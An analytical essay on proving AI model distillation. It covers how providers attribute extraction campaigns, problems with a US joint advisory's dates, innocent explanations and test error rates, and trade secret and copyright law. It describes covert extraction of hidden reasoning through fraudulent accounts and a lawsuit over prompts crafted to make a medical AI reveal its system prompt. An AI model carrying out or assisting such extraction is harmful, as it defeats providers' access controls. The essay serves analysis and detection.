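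A provider therefore has to attribute individual requests, and their content can help. Anthropic says that Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Requests that share a long, unusual instruction probably come from the same software, even when they arrive through different accounts. But distillers can copy each other's instructions, so the provider would still need to know who wrote the software, or at least who ran it.

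The ban on Chinese customers also makes a false identity or a foreign network address weaker evidence of distillation, because even a student in China who wants help with homework has to hide their location. High request volume is ambiguous as well. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out that large businesses' ordinary workloads can produce some of the same signals. Anthropic distinguishes distillation by its combination of enormous volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus on skills that are valuable for training. A company running the same benchmark many times might match part of that description, but it would have no obvious need for thousands of accounts.

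OpenAI has published less about the grounds for its attribution. It blames individuals working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity and says it is unclear whether the rest is related. CyberScoop found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". This is plausible, since explaining how it identified the accounts would help future distillers avoid detection, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the conclusion.

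Agreement among accusers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may not have identified the same actors independently. Anthropic says that partners saw the same actors on their own platforms, but it also shares technical indicators with other developers and the authorities. OpenAI shared information about its July incident with the Frontier Model Forum, and the White House plans to pass information about distillation to American companies, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. If one company wrongly links a network address to Moonshot and three others search their logs for that address, all four will report finding Moonshot.

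### Evidence that the company kept and used the text

Logs can sometimes show what happened to the text afterward, because a distiller may send it back. Anthropic says that Zhipu had Claude clean up reasoning it had earlier extracted from Claude, in 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June. If so, Zhipu had kept the text. It would be strange for a company to make so many requests to put reasoning into a form suited to training if it had no plan to train on it. The logs still wouldn't show which of Zhipu's GLM models were trained on the text, or whether Zhipu discarded the data after a failed experiment.

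A distiller may reveal even more by using the teacher as a programming assistant. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, then launch and monitor training runs. Requests like these could contain the names of datasets and models, the code that connects them, and the results. They could let an investigator link an account to a named student model, which ordinary logs can't do. Anthropic has not published the requests, so it is unclear how much of this information they contain.

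A provider that finds no requests from a company in its logs can't conclude that the company has none of its model's text. Anthropic says that SenseTime's training pipeline included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. The vendors had got them from intermediaries, which recorded and sold the conversations of people who used Claude through them. The logs for these conversations would lead to the intermediaries rather than to SenseTime, and the people who wrote the prompts may not have known about the arrangement.

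The September case against MiniMax depends more on inference. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, and that the service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect conversations for training. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company that wanted to hide its ownership of a profitable reselling business would also leave out its own models. The February case had better evidence on timing, because Anthropic noticed that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and could follow events from the first requests to the launch.

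Anthropic's most specific claim about training is that Alibaba saved Claude's written-out reasoning, converted it into fine-tuning data and used it to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic doesn't say how it knows this. The 151 million exchanges date from May to July, so they can't have contributed to any of these models that Alibaba had finished by the end of April. Anthropic would need earlier records for those. It also says that distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This makes it plausible that the text would have been useful to Alibaba, but it isn't evidence of what Alibaba did with it.

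### The joint advisory and its dates

The US government's fullest statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory published by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI on September 8, 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens in millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

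Counting requests doesn't show how much distilled text mattered to a model's training. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions would be a small share, but distilled text can matter far more than its share suggests, particularly in the last stages of training. The agencies argue that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show distillation to be the "critical core" of these companies' work, but the scale doesn't show that.

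The agencies also name the student models in the advisory. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The release dates don't fit this claim, because DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 models came out.

DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant the names to cover the newer versions. The table shows the first DeepSeek release about a month or more after each American model, a generous allowance for collecting text and training on it.

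| American model on the list | Released | First DeepSeek release that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
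| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3 updates, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI did not use. The agencies probably meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

The mismatch for V3 goes away if the name covers every version up to V3.2, because DeepSeek could then have used all 12 models. The agencies seem to use the name M2 just as loosely. They list Gemini 3 Pro among the teachers of MiniMax's M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a month after M2. MiniMax released an update, M2.1, in December.

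The explanation doesn't work for R1, because DeepSeek last updated R1 in May 2025, before the release of Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It doesn't make the stated period correct either, because GPT-5 and the two Claude models were not publicly available in mid-2025. The agencies' sentence can't be right as written unless DeepSeek had access to unreleased models, which the agencies don't allege.

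The agencies most likely had a list of models that DeepSeek queried until late 2025 or later, and attached it to DeepSeek's two best-known products. Their list for Moonshot also supports this explanation. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so Moonshot could have used it without an OpenAI account. If so, the lists are evidence of which models the companies used, and the statements about training are inferences from that use.

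The advisory gives almost no support to the best-known suspicion, that the original R1 owed its reasoning ability to an American model. On the most generous reading, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller OpenAI model, of the models it lists, were available in time. The list omits OpenAI's o1, which ranked near the top for R1 in Rawat and colleagues' test. None of this clears DeepSeek, because the agencies may hold better evidence than they published, and the Gemini previews came out at the right time to explain the Gemini-like phrases that Paech noticed in the May 2025 version of R1.

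### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. eSecurity Planet reports that the ministry called distillation a widely used, neutral technique and said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds. Its first point doesn't answer the charge, since the agencies also describe distillation as legitimate and object to the covert extraction. Its complaint about missing facts is harder to dismiss, because the accusers have published totals and conclusions but not the records behind them, and the one detailed claim that outsiders can check against public dates was partly wrong.

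The Chinese replies have been just as short of detail. China's foreign ministry called the White House's April accusations "groundless". In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms, and that Anthropic's claims against Alibaba reflected anxiety about losing its lead. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

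In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, and officials named Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as one of them. Shen reported that researchers called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed to the lack of evidence. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, noted that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

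The joke leaves out an earlier period when Fable 5 was available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that access resumed on July 1. Anthropic had suspended the model on June 12, after the US government placed export controls on it. Moonshot could therefore have collected text from Fable 5 by June 12, 33 days before K3's launch. It wouldn't have needed to train the whole model in that time, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on new text in the last weeks. Xian's argument is strong against Fable 5 having shaped K3 from the beginning, but it does little to rule out a contribution to the final stage.

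The agencies repeated the accusation in September, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's report from the same month doesn't support this. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or its more restricted Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned. It says the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Claude Opus. Anthropic's logs should show whether accounts it links to Moonshot used Fable 5 before June 12 and how much text they received, but nobody has published that information.

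## Innocent explanations and error rates

A model can resemble a competitor's model, or even have been trained on text the competitor's model generated, without its developer ever having queried that model. An investigator without the provider's logs has to consider several innocent explanations, which cause false positives on different tests.

### How a student can resemble a teacher its developer never queried

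The most obvious source is the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least widely linked, so a developer's exposure depends on which sites it collects pages from.

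DeepSeek gives this explanation for its own models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek also told peer reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

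This could explain why V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. It explains any resemblance to o1 less well, because OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, only three months before V3, and hid its full reasoning. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report also imply that only about 11% of pages contained any AI text in January 2025.

Even a very rare quirk can spread through the web. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken producer from an earlier safety experiment, as if the company had been involved in training it. Anthropic attributed this to about 150,000 published transcripts of the experiment in the model's pre-training data. Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Maps* that the transcripts contained Claude 3's outputs and that Anthropic had collected them from the web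 by accident.

If a competitor had collected the same pages, its model might have mentioned Jones Foods too. The two models would then have shared a mistake almost as distinctive as a canary, even though the competitor had never queried Claude. An investigator who relies on a rare quirk therefore has to check that no text containing it was ever public. Anthropic now adds machine-readable strings to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can filter out those transcripts.

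Training on public datasets of model outputs is harder to distinguish from direct distillation. These datasets may contain thousands of complete answers from one teacher, in the form a student needs. A developer who downloads one has much the same training data as a developer who queried the teacher, so every test of the student's text could correctly point to that teacher without showing who collected its answers.

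A model can also pick up a teacher's style through an intermediate model. If one company distills a teacher with permission and releases the result, another company may train on the released model's answers without knowing where that model's style came from. A test could then identify the original teacher as the source, especially if the intermediate model isn't among the candidates.

The remaining explanations involve no text from the teacher. Two companies may have built their models on the same public base model, in which case the weights will match and the styles and mistakes may be similar. Or they may have trained on the same human-written material, including the questions investigators use. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) found 43 documented uses of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, in training and only 25 in evaluation. Shared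 mistakes on public benchmarks may therefore come from shared training material.

| Explanation | Tests it can mislead | Tests it should not mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text on the web | Style, self-identification, shared mistakes, token probabilities, sensitive watermark tests | Weight comparison |
| A public dataset of the teacher's outputs | Every test of the student's text, including watermark tests | Weight comparison; tests for logged answers that were never public |
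| An intermediate model distilled from the teacher | Style, shared mistakes, token probabilities; watermark tests, if the mark survives | Weight comparison, unless the student also reuses weights; tests for logged answers |
| A shared base model | Weight comparison, style, shared mistakes, token agreement | Tests that use the shared base as the reference model |
| The same human-written data | Style, shared mistakes, token agreement | Weight comparison, watermark tests, random canaries |

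### How entangled models are

Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, a system of AI agents that runs on Anthropic's Claude Code, to measure how heavily models depend on one another. It gathers a model's official papers, descriptions and code, works out which names refer to the same model or dataset, and records each dependency with a supporting passage. It then repeats the process for the models and datasets it finds. Another Claude model checked the dependencies against the cited sources, and the researchers counted only those it marked as verified.

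ModSleuth found 1,060 verified dependencies across four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. GPT-5.5 Pro, the best of the other AI tools tested, found 314. The full graph had 2,526 models and datasets and 9,112 links, with chains of up to eight steps.

A broader count of everything leading to the four releases gave 1,654 verified links. For each release, between 75% and 82% of the links came from outside the developer's organization. Only 28 links involved reusing another model's weights, while 350 involved operations such as generating, rewriting or filtering training data. Comparing weights would miss nearly all of this dependence.

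Even the models' developers did not know about some dependencies. The main paper for DR Tulu, a research model from the nonprofit Ai2, says that OpenAI's models generated its training data. But an appendix mentions data from another Ai2 system, ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. If a test identified Claude as a teacher of DR Tulu, the result would probably be correct, although a reader of the main paper would take it for a false positive. A developer's sincere denial is therefore only limited evidence that its model never learned from a particular teacher.

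These counts include many links that would not mislead a test. Olmo 3's developers tried to avoid data from Meta's Llama because of its license, but Hong and colleagues traced some of the model's training prompts to math problems that Llama had rewritten. Those prompts would probably leave little of Llama's style in Olmo 3, because student models usually learn to reproduce the answers, not the questions. But ModSleuth can find only dependencies that someone has disclosed, so the true number is higher, particularly for closed models.

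Adhikesaven and colleagues used Claude to both find and check the dependencies, so the two stages may share errors. The maps that Hong and colleagues built by hand support the overall findings. They recorded 2,778 dependencies across 15 model families, with chains of up to nine steps. Every family except Alpaca, an early student of an OpenAI model, depended on some sources that nobody had named.

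### Several teachers and rewritten text

Most detection trials train each student on one teacher's outputs, but real training data often mixes outputs from several. Nemotron-PrismMath, a dataset used to train some of Nvidia's models, contains problems and solutions from two Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is itself a Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's outputs. A test of a model trained on this dataset could reasonably identify Qwen, R1 or neither as the teacher.

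Rawat and colleagues' reference-based test measures how much better a student predicts each candidate teacher's text than an earlier model does. They tried it on one student with several teachers, X-Coder, a programming model trained on code from R1, a large Qwen model and others. They report that a teacher-specific signal remained, even on math problems. But one example doesn't show how the result depends on each teacher's share of the data, and a test that identifies only one teacher can't describe such a student correctly.

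Rawat and colleagues don't know which teacher their method would identify if teacher B paraphrased text generated by teacher A. It could identify A, B, some mixture or neither, and they suggest that the result depends on how much of A's style survives the paraphrasing.

Chen and Du trained suspect models on paraphrases of a Qwen teacher's reasoning, written either by the teacher or by a Mistral model. Paraphrasing lowered the suspects' scores, and Mistral's paraphrases lowered them further. The suspects scored between the distilled and independent control models, though each still scored above all 20 independent controls (p ≈ 0.048). When the researchers trained new distilled controls on paraphrased text, the test separated the groups cleanly again. But they tested only for the Qwen teacher, so the experiment doesn't show whether Mistral would have been a better match.

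### Why a tiny p-value can leave a lot of doubt

For all 19 of Rawat and colleagues' student models, the rankings favored the true teacher so consistently that the p-values against a random ranking were below $10^{-70}$. But the researchers' full test, which also requires a clear margin over the second candidate, detected distillation in only 13. The rankings for the other six were certainly not random, but the margins were too small to show distillation.

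A model that wasn't distilled from another can still have a tiny p-value. In the test for o1's unusual characters, one of the controls, Google's Gemma-3-12B, had a p-value of $5 \times 10^{-11}$. This is strong evidence that the model treats the two forms of o1's text differently, but there could be many innocent reasons for the difference.

To get from the evidence to the probability of innocence, an investigator needs to know how probable the evidence would be if the developer were innocent. That is an average over all the innocent explanations $H_j$:

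$$P(E \mid \text{innocent}) = \sum_j P(H_j \mid \text{innocent})\,P(E \mid H_j).$$

Suppose 1% of innocent developers trained on a public dataset of the teacher's answers, which would produce a positive result 70% of the time. For the other 99%, a positive result could occur only by chance, with a probability of $10^{-121}$. The overall probability of a positive result for an innocent developer is 0.007, almost all of it from the public dataset. If direct distillation would also produce a positive result 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 100, and a smaller p-value wouldn't change it.

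### From published error counts to a probability

In the published counts, the reference-based test identified the true teacher for 13 of the 19 students, or about 68%. When the true teacher was not among the candidates, the test named a wrong teacher for none of the 19 students if the threshold had been set using other students of the same teachers. If it had been set using only other teachers' students, the test named a wrong teacher for five, or about 26%.

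Zero errors in 19 trials doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-q)^{19}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/19} \approx 0.146.$$

The 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is therefore about 15%, which gives a positive result a likelihood ratio of 0.684/0.146, or about 4.7. With the measured rate of five in 19, the ratio is 13/5, or 2.6. The 95% upper bound on that measured rate is about 48%, which would reduce the ratio to 1.4.

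Multiplying the starting odds by these ratios gives the probability that the named model really was the teacher:

| Probability before the test | Same teacher used to set the threshold, error rate at upper bound (ratio 4.7) | Only other teachers used, measured error rate (ratio 2.6) | Only other teachers used, error rate at upper bound (ratio 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 10% | 34% | 22% | 14% |
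| 25% | 61% | 46% | 32% |
| 50% | 82% | 72% | 59% |
| 80% | 95% | 91% | 85% |

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability. An investigator who picks a suspect only because its model is good might start at 1%, and would still be at 5% or less after a positive result. One who has strong usage records might start at 80% and reach 95%. With the error rates in the first two columns, a negative result would lower a starting probability of 50% to between 27% and 30%.

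The ratio of 4.7 is a cautious estimate because the trial included so few students. If the true error rate were 1%, the ratio would be 68, and a positive result would raise a starting probability of 10% to 88%. The test may be this good when its threshold suits the teacher, but 19 students are too few to establish that.

In other respects, the calculation overstates the test's reliability. The 19 students shared three teachers and four base models, so they are not 19 independent trials. If errors depended entirely on the teacher, there would be only three independent cases, and zero errors in three gives an upper bound of 63% on the error rate. The averages also hide large differences. For GPT-OSS alone, with a threshold set on other teachers' students, there were six detections and four wrong names among six students, a ratio of only 1.5.

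The error count includes every misidentified teacher, but an accuser usually suspects one in particular. If the errors were spread evenly among the other candidates, the chance of falsely naming that teacher would be lower and the ratio higher. But if the accuser's model closely resembles the true teacher, it could be the one named in most of the errors.

The biggest gap in this trial is that all 19 students had been distilled from some model. The counts therefore measure only how often the test identifies the wrong teacher for a distilled student, and the table applies only if the investigator already knows that the student was distilled. Rawat and colleagues did not measure how often the test wrongly identifies a teacher for a model that was never distilled, and that rate could be higher or lower.

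### What a sound validation study would contain

Measuring the false positive rate requires control models that never learned from the teacher, even indirectly. Models learn from each other's outputs in so many ways that investigators can't assume any recent public model qualifies. Rawat and colleagues paired some models from different American companies because legal constraints limit distillation between them. They also included Qwen models, but acknowledged that earlier distillation is harder to rule out for those. Relying on legal constraints is reasonable for a first study, but it assumes that companies obey the rules, which an accuser disputes.

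Zhang and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a developer collects a dataset that contains the disputed text, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove that text before training. Researchers could build a better test by doing this with many small models, so that the distilled models and the controls would differ only in whether their training data included the teacher's text.

The study should also include a separate control group for each innocent explanation. Models in one group could train on web pages that contain some of the teacher's text, those in another on a public dataset of the teacher's answers, and those in a third on answers from one of the teacher's students. Other groups could share the teacher's base model or its human-written training data. Researchers should report the error rate for each group, because an average could hide a high rate in one of them.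 Rezaei and Liu found that the false positive rate of membership inference on some groups of examples was up to several thousand times the overall rate.

The number of controls limits how low a false positive rate a study can establish. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 independent clean models with no false positives, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Chen and Du's method similarly needs 999 independent controls to reach a p-value of 0.001. In their watermark trial, Chang and colleagues used 1,200 distilled students but measured false positives on 129 combinations of clean models and sampling temperatures (settings that control how random a model's answers are). Even if all 129 were independent and none gave a false positive, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate would be 2.3%.

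Researchers also need far more than three teachers, and they should set the threshold without using any students of the teacher they are testing. The candidate teachers should include close relatives of that teacher. Some students should have several teachers or train on rewritten text, and some should come from people who are trying to evade the test. To check whether results from small models hold for large ones, researchers would need large models from developers who know the training data and are willing to disclose it.

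The trials should be blind. One team would train the models and give a third party a list of those that learned from the teacher. A second team would run the test and submit its conclusions before seeing the list. The second team shouldn't know how many of the models are distilled, since that would help it choose a threshold.

Before the trial, that team should publish its prompts, candidates, reference models and threshold, along with its rules for combining results and for reaching no decision. Otherwise it could adjust these choices, perhaps unconsciously, until the results looked good. Investigators need the same discipline when they test real suspects. They should report every model they tested, including those they did not accuse, because if they test 100 innocent models with a false positive rate of 2%, there is an 87% chance that at least one will test positive.

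## What a plaintiff must prove

A company that sues over distillation in the United States has to rely on an existing legal claim, most likely trade secret misappropriation, copyright infringement or breach of contract, because distillation is not a claim in itself. Each claim requires proof of different facts, so a perfect test of whether a model was trained on the teacher's text could decide one case and be almost irrelevant to another.

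### What the trade secret would be

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Under 18 U.S.C. 1839, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it is valuable because competitors don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly.

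Secrecy is the hardest thing to prove in a distillation case, because the provider sells the teacher model's answers to anyone with an account, and many customers publish them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* favors tough government action but still calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

A plaintiff could try to name something other than the answers as the trade secret. The teacher's weights probably qualify, but a distiller never obtains them. The distiller wants the teacher's general ability, but that is too vague to claim. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that a growing number of courts require a plaintiff to identify the secret with "sufficient particularity", so a company can't just claim whatever its model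 does.

Hidden reasoning traces fit the definition better because the provider deliberately withholds them, they are valuable for training, and a judge could examine the specific texts in private. Extracting them, as OpenAI says the operators of the July campaign did, is therefore much closer to taking a secret than ordinary prompting. The plaintiff would have to show that the distiller received the hidden trace itself, not a reconstruction like those Anthropic says DeepSeek requested.

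The measures to protect the secret need only be reasonable. In its suit against OpenAI, xAI listed confidentiality agreements, restricted access to code, multi-factor authentication and monitoring for unusual downloads. The provider of a public model can point to hidden traces, account bans and terms of service. But if thousands of users can extract a secret with the right prompts, and the provider knows this but doesn't fix it, a court may well doubt that the measures were reasonable.

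### Scraped quotes and extracted prompts

The most helpful precedent for a plaintiff is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife had a database of life insurance premiums and a website where anyone could get individual quotes for free. A hacker working for its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes from the site. In 2020, the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, because a program can collect far more quotes than a person and so capture much of the database. The trial court then found misappropriation, and the appeals court upheld that finding in 2024.

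A competitor that distills a model also uses automation to collect answers that anyone can get one at a time. But Compulife's secret was a stored database, so the court could ask how much of it the hacker had taken. A language model generates each answer on request, so the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in February were not part of an existing secret collection.

A plaintiff could argue that the trade secret is the relationship between prompts and answers, and that enough examples reveal it. The court would have to decide how many examples are enough, which depends on how closely a student model trained on them can reproduce the teacher's behavior. *Compulife* does not address that question, and it binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

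*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in Massachusetts in February 2025, concerns a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI service for doctors, alleged that someone at its competitor Pathway used another person's medical credentials to get access, then entered prompts designed to make the service reveal those instructions.

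A system prompt is easier to defend as a trade secret than ordinary answers are, because it is a fixed text that people wrote and that the company may never have meant customers to see. The company may also have meant to keep hidden reasoning from customers, but the model generates a new trace for each problem. The complaint shows how a company might frame a trade secret claim, but it contains only one side's allegations and sets no precedent.

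### Improper means and reverse engineering

Even if a plaintiff proves that it had a secret, the law allows competitors to discover it by fair means. Section 1839 lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage as improper means, but excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery. A distiller can argue that prompting a model and studying its answers is reverse engineering, like buying a lock and taking it apart to learn how it works.

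The plaintiff's best reply is that the distiller lied to get access. The fraudulent accounts alleged by Anthropic and the US agencies therefore matter to the claim itself, as well as to identifying the people behind them. But the distiller must have got the secret through the lie. If any honest customer could have got the same answers, the distiller gained nothing by using a false name that it couldn't have got by proper means. The argument is stronger for hidden reasoning, which the provider withholds from honest customers too.

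Many providers' terms also prohibit reverse engineering. Violating that term breaches the contract, but it doesn't clearly make reverse engineering an improper means. The statute refers to breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and a customer who promises not to build a competing model has not promised to keep the answers secret.

Just Security suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, may fit better than trade secret law because distillers used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. A claim under the Act would not require a trade secret. It would concern how the distiller gained access, so testing the student model would add little.

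### What the complaint must contain

A plaintiff usually can't demand the defendant's internal documents until its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. When deciding that motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's specific factual allegations are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. The failure of xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard this standard can be to meet without access to a competitor's internal information.

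xAI sued in September 2025, after eight of its employees had left for OpenAI. It alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded the source code for its Grok model to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code to his own device. An OpenAI recruiter had communicated with departing employees over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and some of the downloads took place while they were negotiating job offers.

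In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to revise it. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). As Beck Reed Riden explain, xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the secrets, put them into its systems or made job offers depend on them. Li never started work at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer. xAI had obtained a court order that temporarily barred him from working there, which protected xAI's code but also removed the most obvious way OpenAI could have used it.

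xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused, saying that xAI should have investigated sufficiently before it sued, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). In June she dismissed the revised complaint without another chance to amend it. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Nor had xAI shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds.

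A complaint about distillation would fail for similar reasons if it alleged only that unknown accounts collected text and that a competitor later released a good model. But a provider with detailed logs could have a stronger case than xAI. The engineers in xAI's case allegedly took the code before they worked for OpenAI, while Anthropic says it traced accounts to researchers already at DeepSeek. If those researchers collected text as part of their jobs, DeepSeek itself acquired it.

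Improper acquisition of a trade secret is misappropriation even if the defendant never uses it, so a plaintiff who can show that a company fraudulently extracted hidden reasoning might not have to prove that the company trained a model on the text. The plaintiff would probably still need evidence of use to win large damages.

Beck Reed Riden describes several cases in which courts inferred use from what outsiders could see. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), a judge let a claim proceed because the complaint alleged that the two companies' software shared the same bugs, a version of the common-errors argument. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), the new company of WeRide's former chief executive demonstrated advanced self-driving technology ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The new company had also placed its radar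 in the same unusual position on the roof as WeRide's, where WeRide's code would work. The judge granted a preliminary injunction.

Rapid development is weaker evidence against a language model developer, because the whole industry improves quickly and an established developer already has most of the skills it needs. It can even help the defense, as in Randy Xian's argument based on the release dates of Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

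Tests of the student model could be more useful when the plaintiff files the complaint than at final judgment, because the complaint only has to make the claim plausible. A clear match with the teacher's text, combined with logs that connect the defendant to the teacher, would give a judge much more than xAI offered. If the judge let the case proceed, the plaintiff could seek the training data.

A claim against a Chinese developer must also fall within the statute's reach. Under 18 U.S.C. 1837, the statute covers foreigners' conduct abroad if they committed an act in furtherance of it in the United States. A provider would presumably argue that sending fraudulent requests to U.S. servers is such an act.

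### Who owns a model's output

A copyright plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression protected by it. Distillation claims are likely to fail on ownership because, as Karim (2026) points out in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, copyright requires a human author. A US appeals court confirmed this requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Karim concludes that if a model's outputs have no copyright, training another model on them does not infringe under traditional doctrine.

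Some outputs do contain human expression. A customer may paste in an essay for the model to edit, or the model may reproduce part of a novel. But the copyright would belong to the customer or the novelist, not the company complaining about distillation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms have also assigned customers whatever rights the companies have in outputs. A provider suing over its outputs may therefore have to explain why it still owns rights it assigned, if those rights ever existed. It could argue that a customer who opened an account by fraud can't rely on the terms, but this would not satisfy copyright's requirement of a human author.

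Copyright doesn't protect methods. Karim cites *Lotus v. Borland*, in which an appeals court treated a spreadsheet program's menu commands as an uncopyrightable method of operation. Even if the teacher's worked solutions were copyrighted, the copyright would cover their wording, not the problem-solving methods the student learned from them.

A plaintiff that owns protected text can prove copying directly, for example by finding the text in the defendant's files. Without direct evidence, courts infer copying from the defendant's access to the work and similarity to it. Usage records are good evidence of access. The similarity must be enough to suggest copying rather than coincidence or a common source, and the copied part must include enough protected expression to infringe.

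Most tests for distillation address only the first requirement. A watermark could show that a student trained on the teacher's text without showing which sentences its developer copied. An inherited style is also a poor basis for an infringement claim, because copyright does not protect style as such. A long passage extracted word for word from the student would be much better evidence. But the infringing copy need not be in the student, since the developer also copies the text when saving it as training data.

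### How far *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* reaches

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on whether AI training is fair use, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Fair use allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. The court held that Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, had not made fair use of material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service.

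The opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) explains how Ross built its search engine. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. To write the questions, the contractor and its subcontractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by Thomson Reuters' editors. Ross trained its system on the memos. The finished engine showed users only passages from public court opinions, not the headnotes.

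A headnote and an independently written question might use similar words because both draw on the same opinion, so the evidence of copying had to account for that common source. Ross's own expert said that the questions for 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes but differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge compared all three texts and found that, for 2,243 of the headnotes, the question was so similar to the headnote and so unlike the opinion that no reasonable juror could deny copying.

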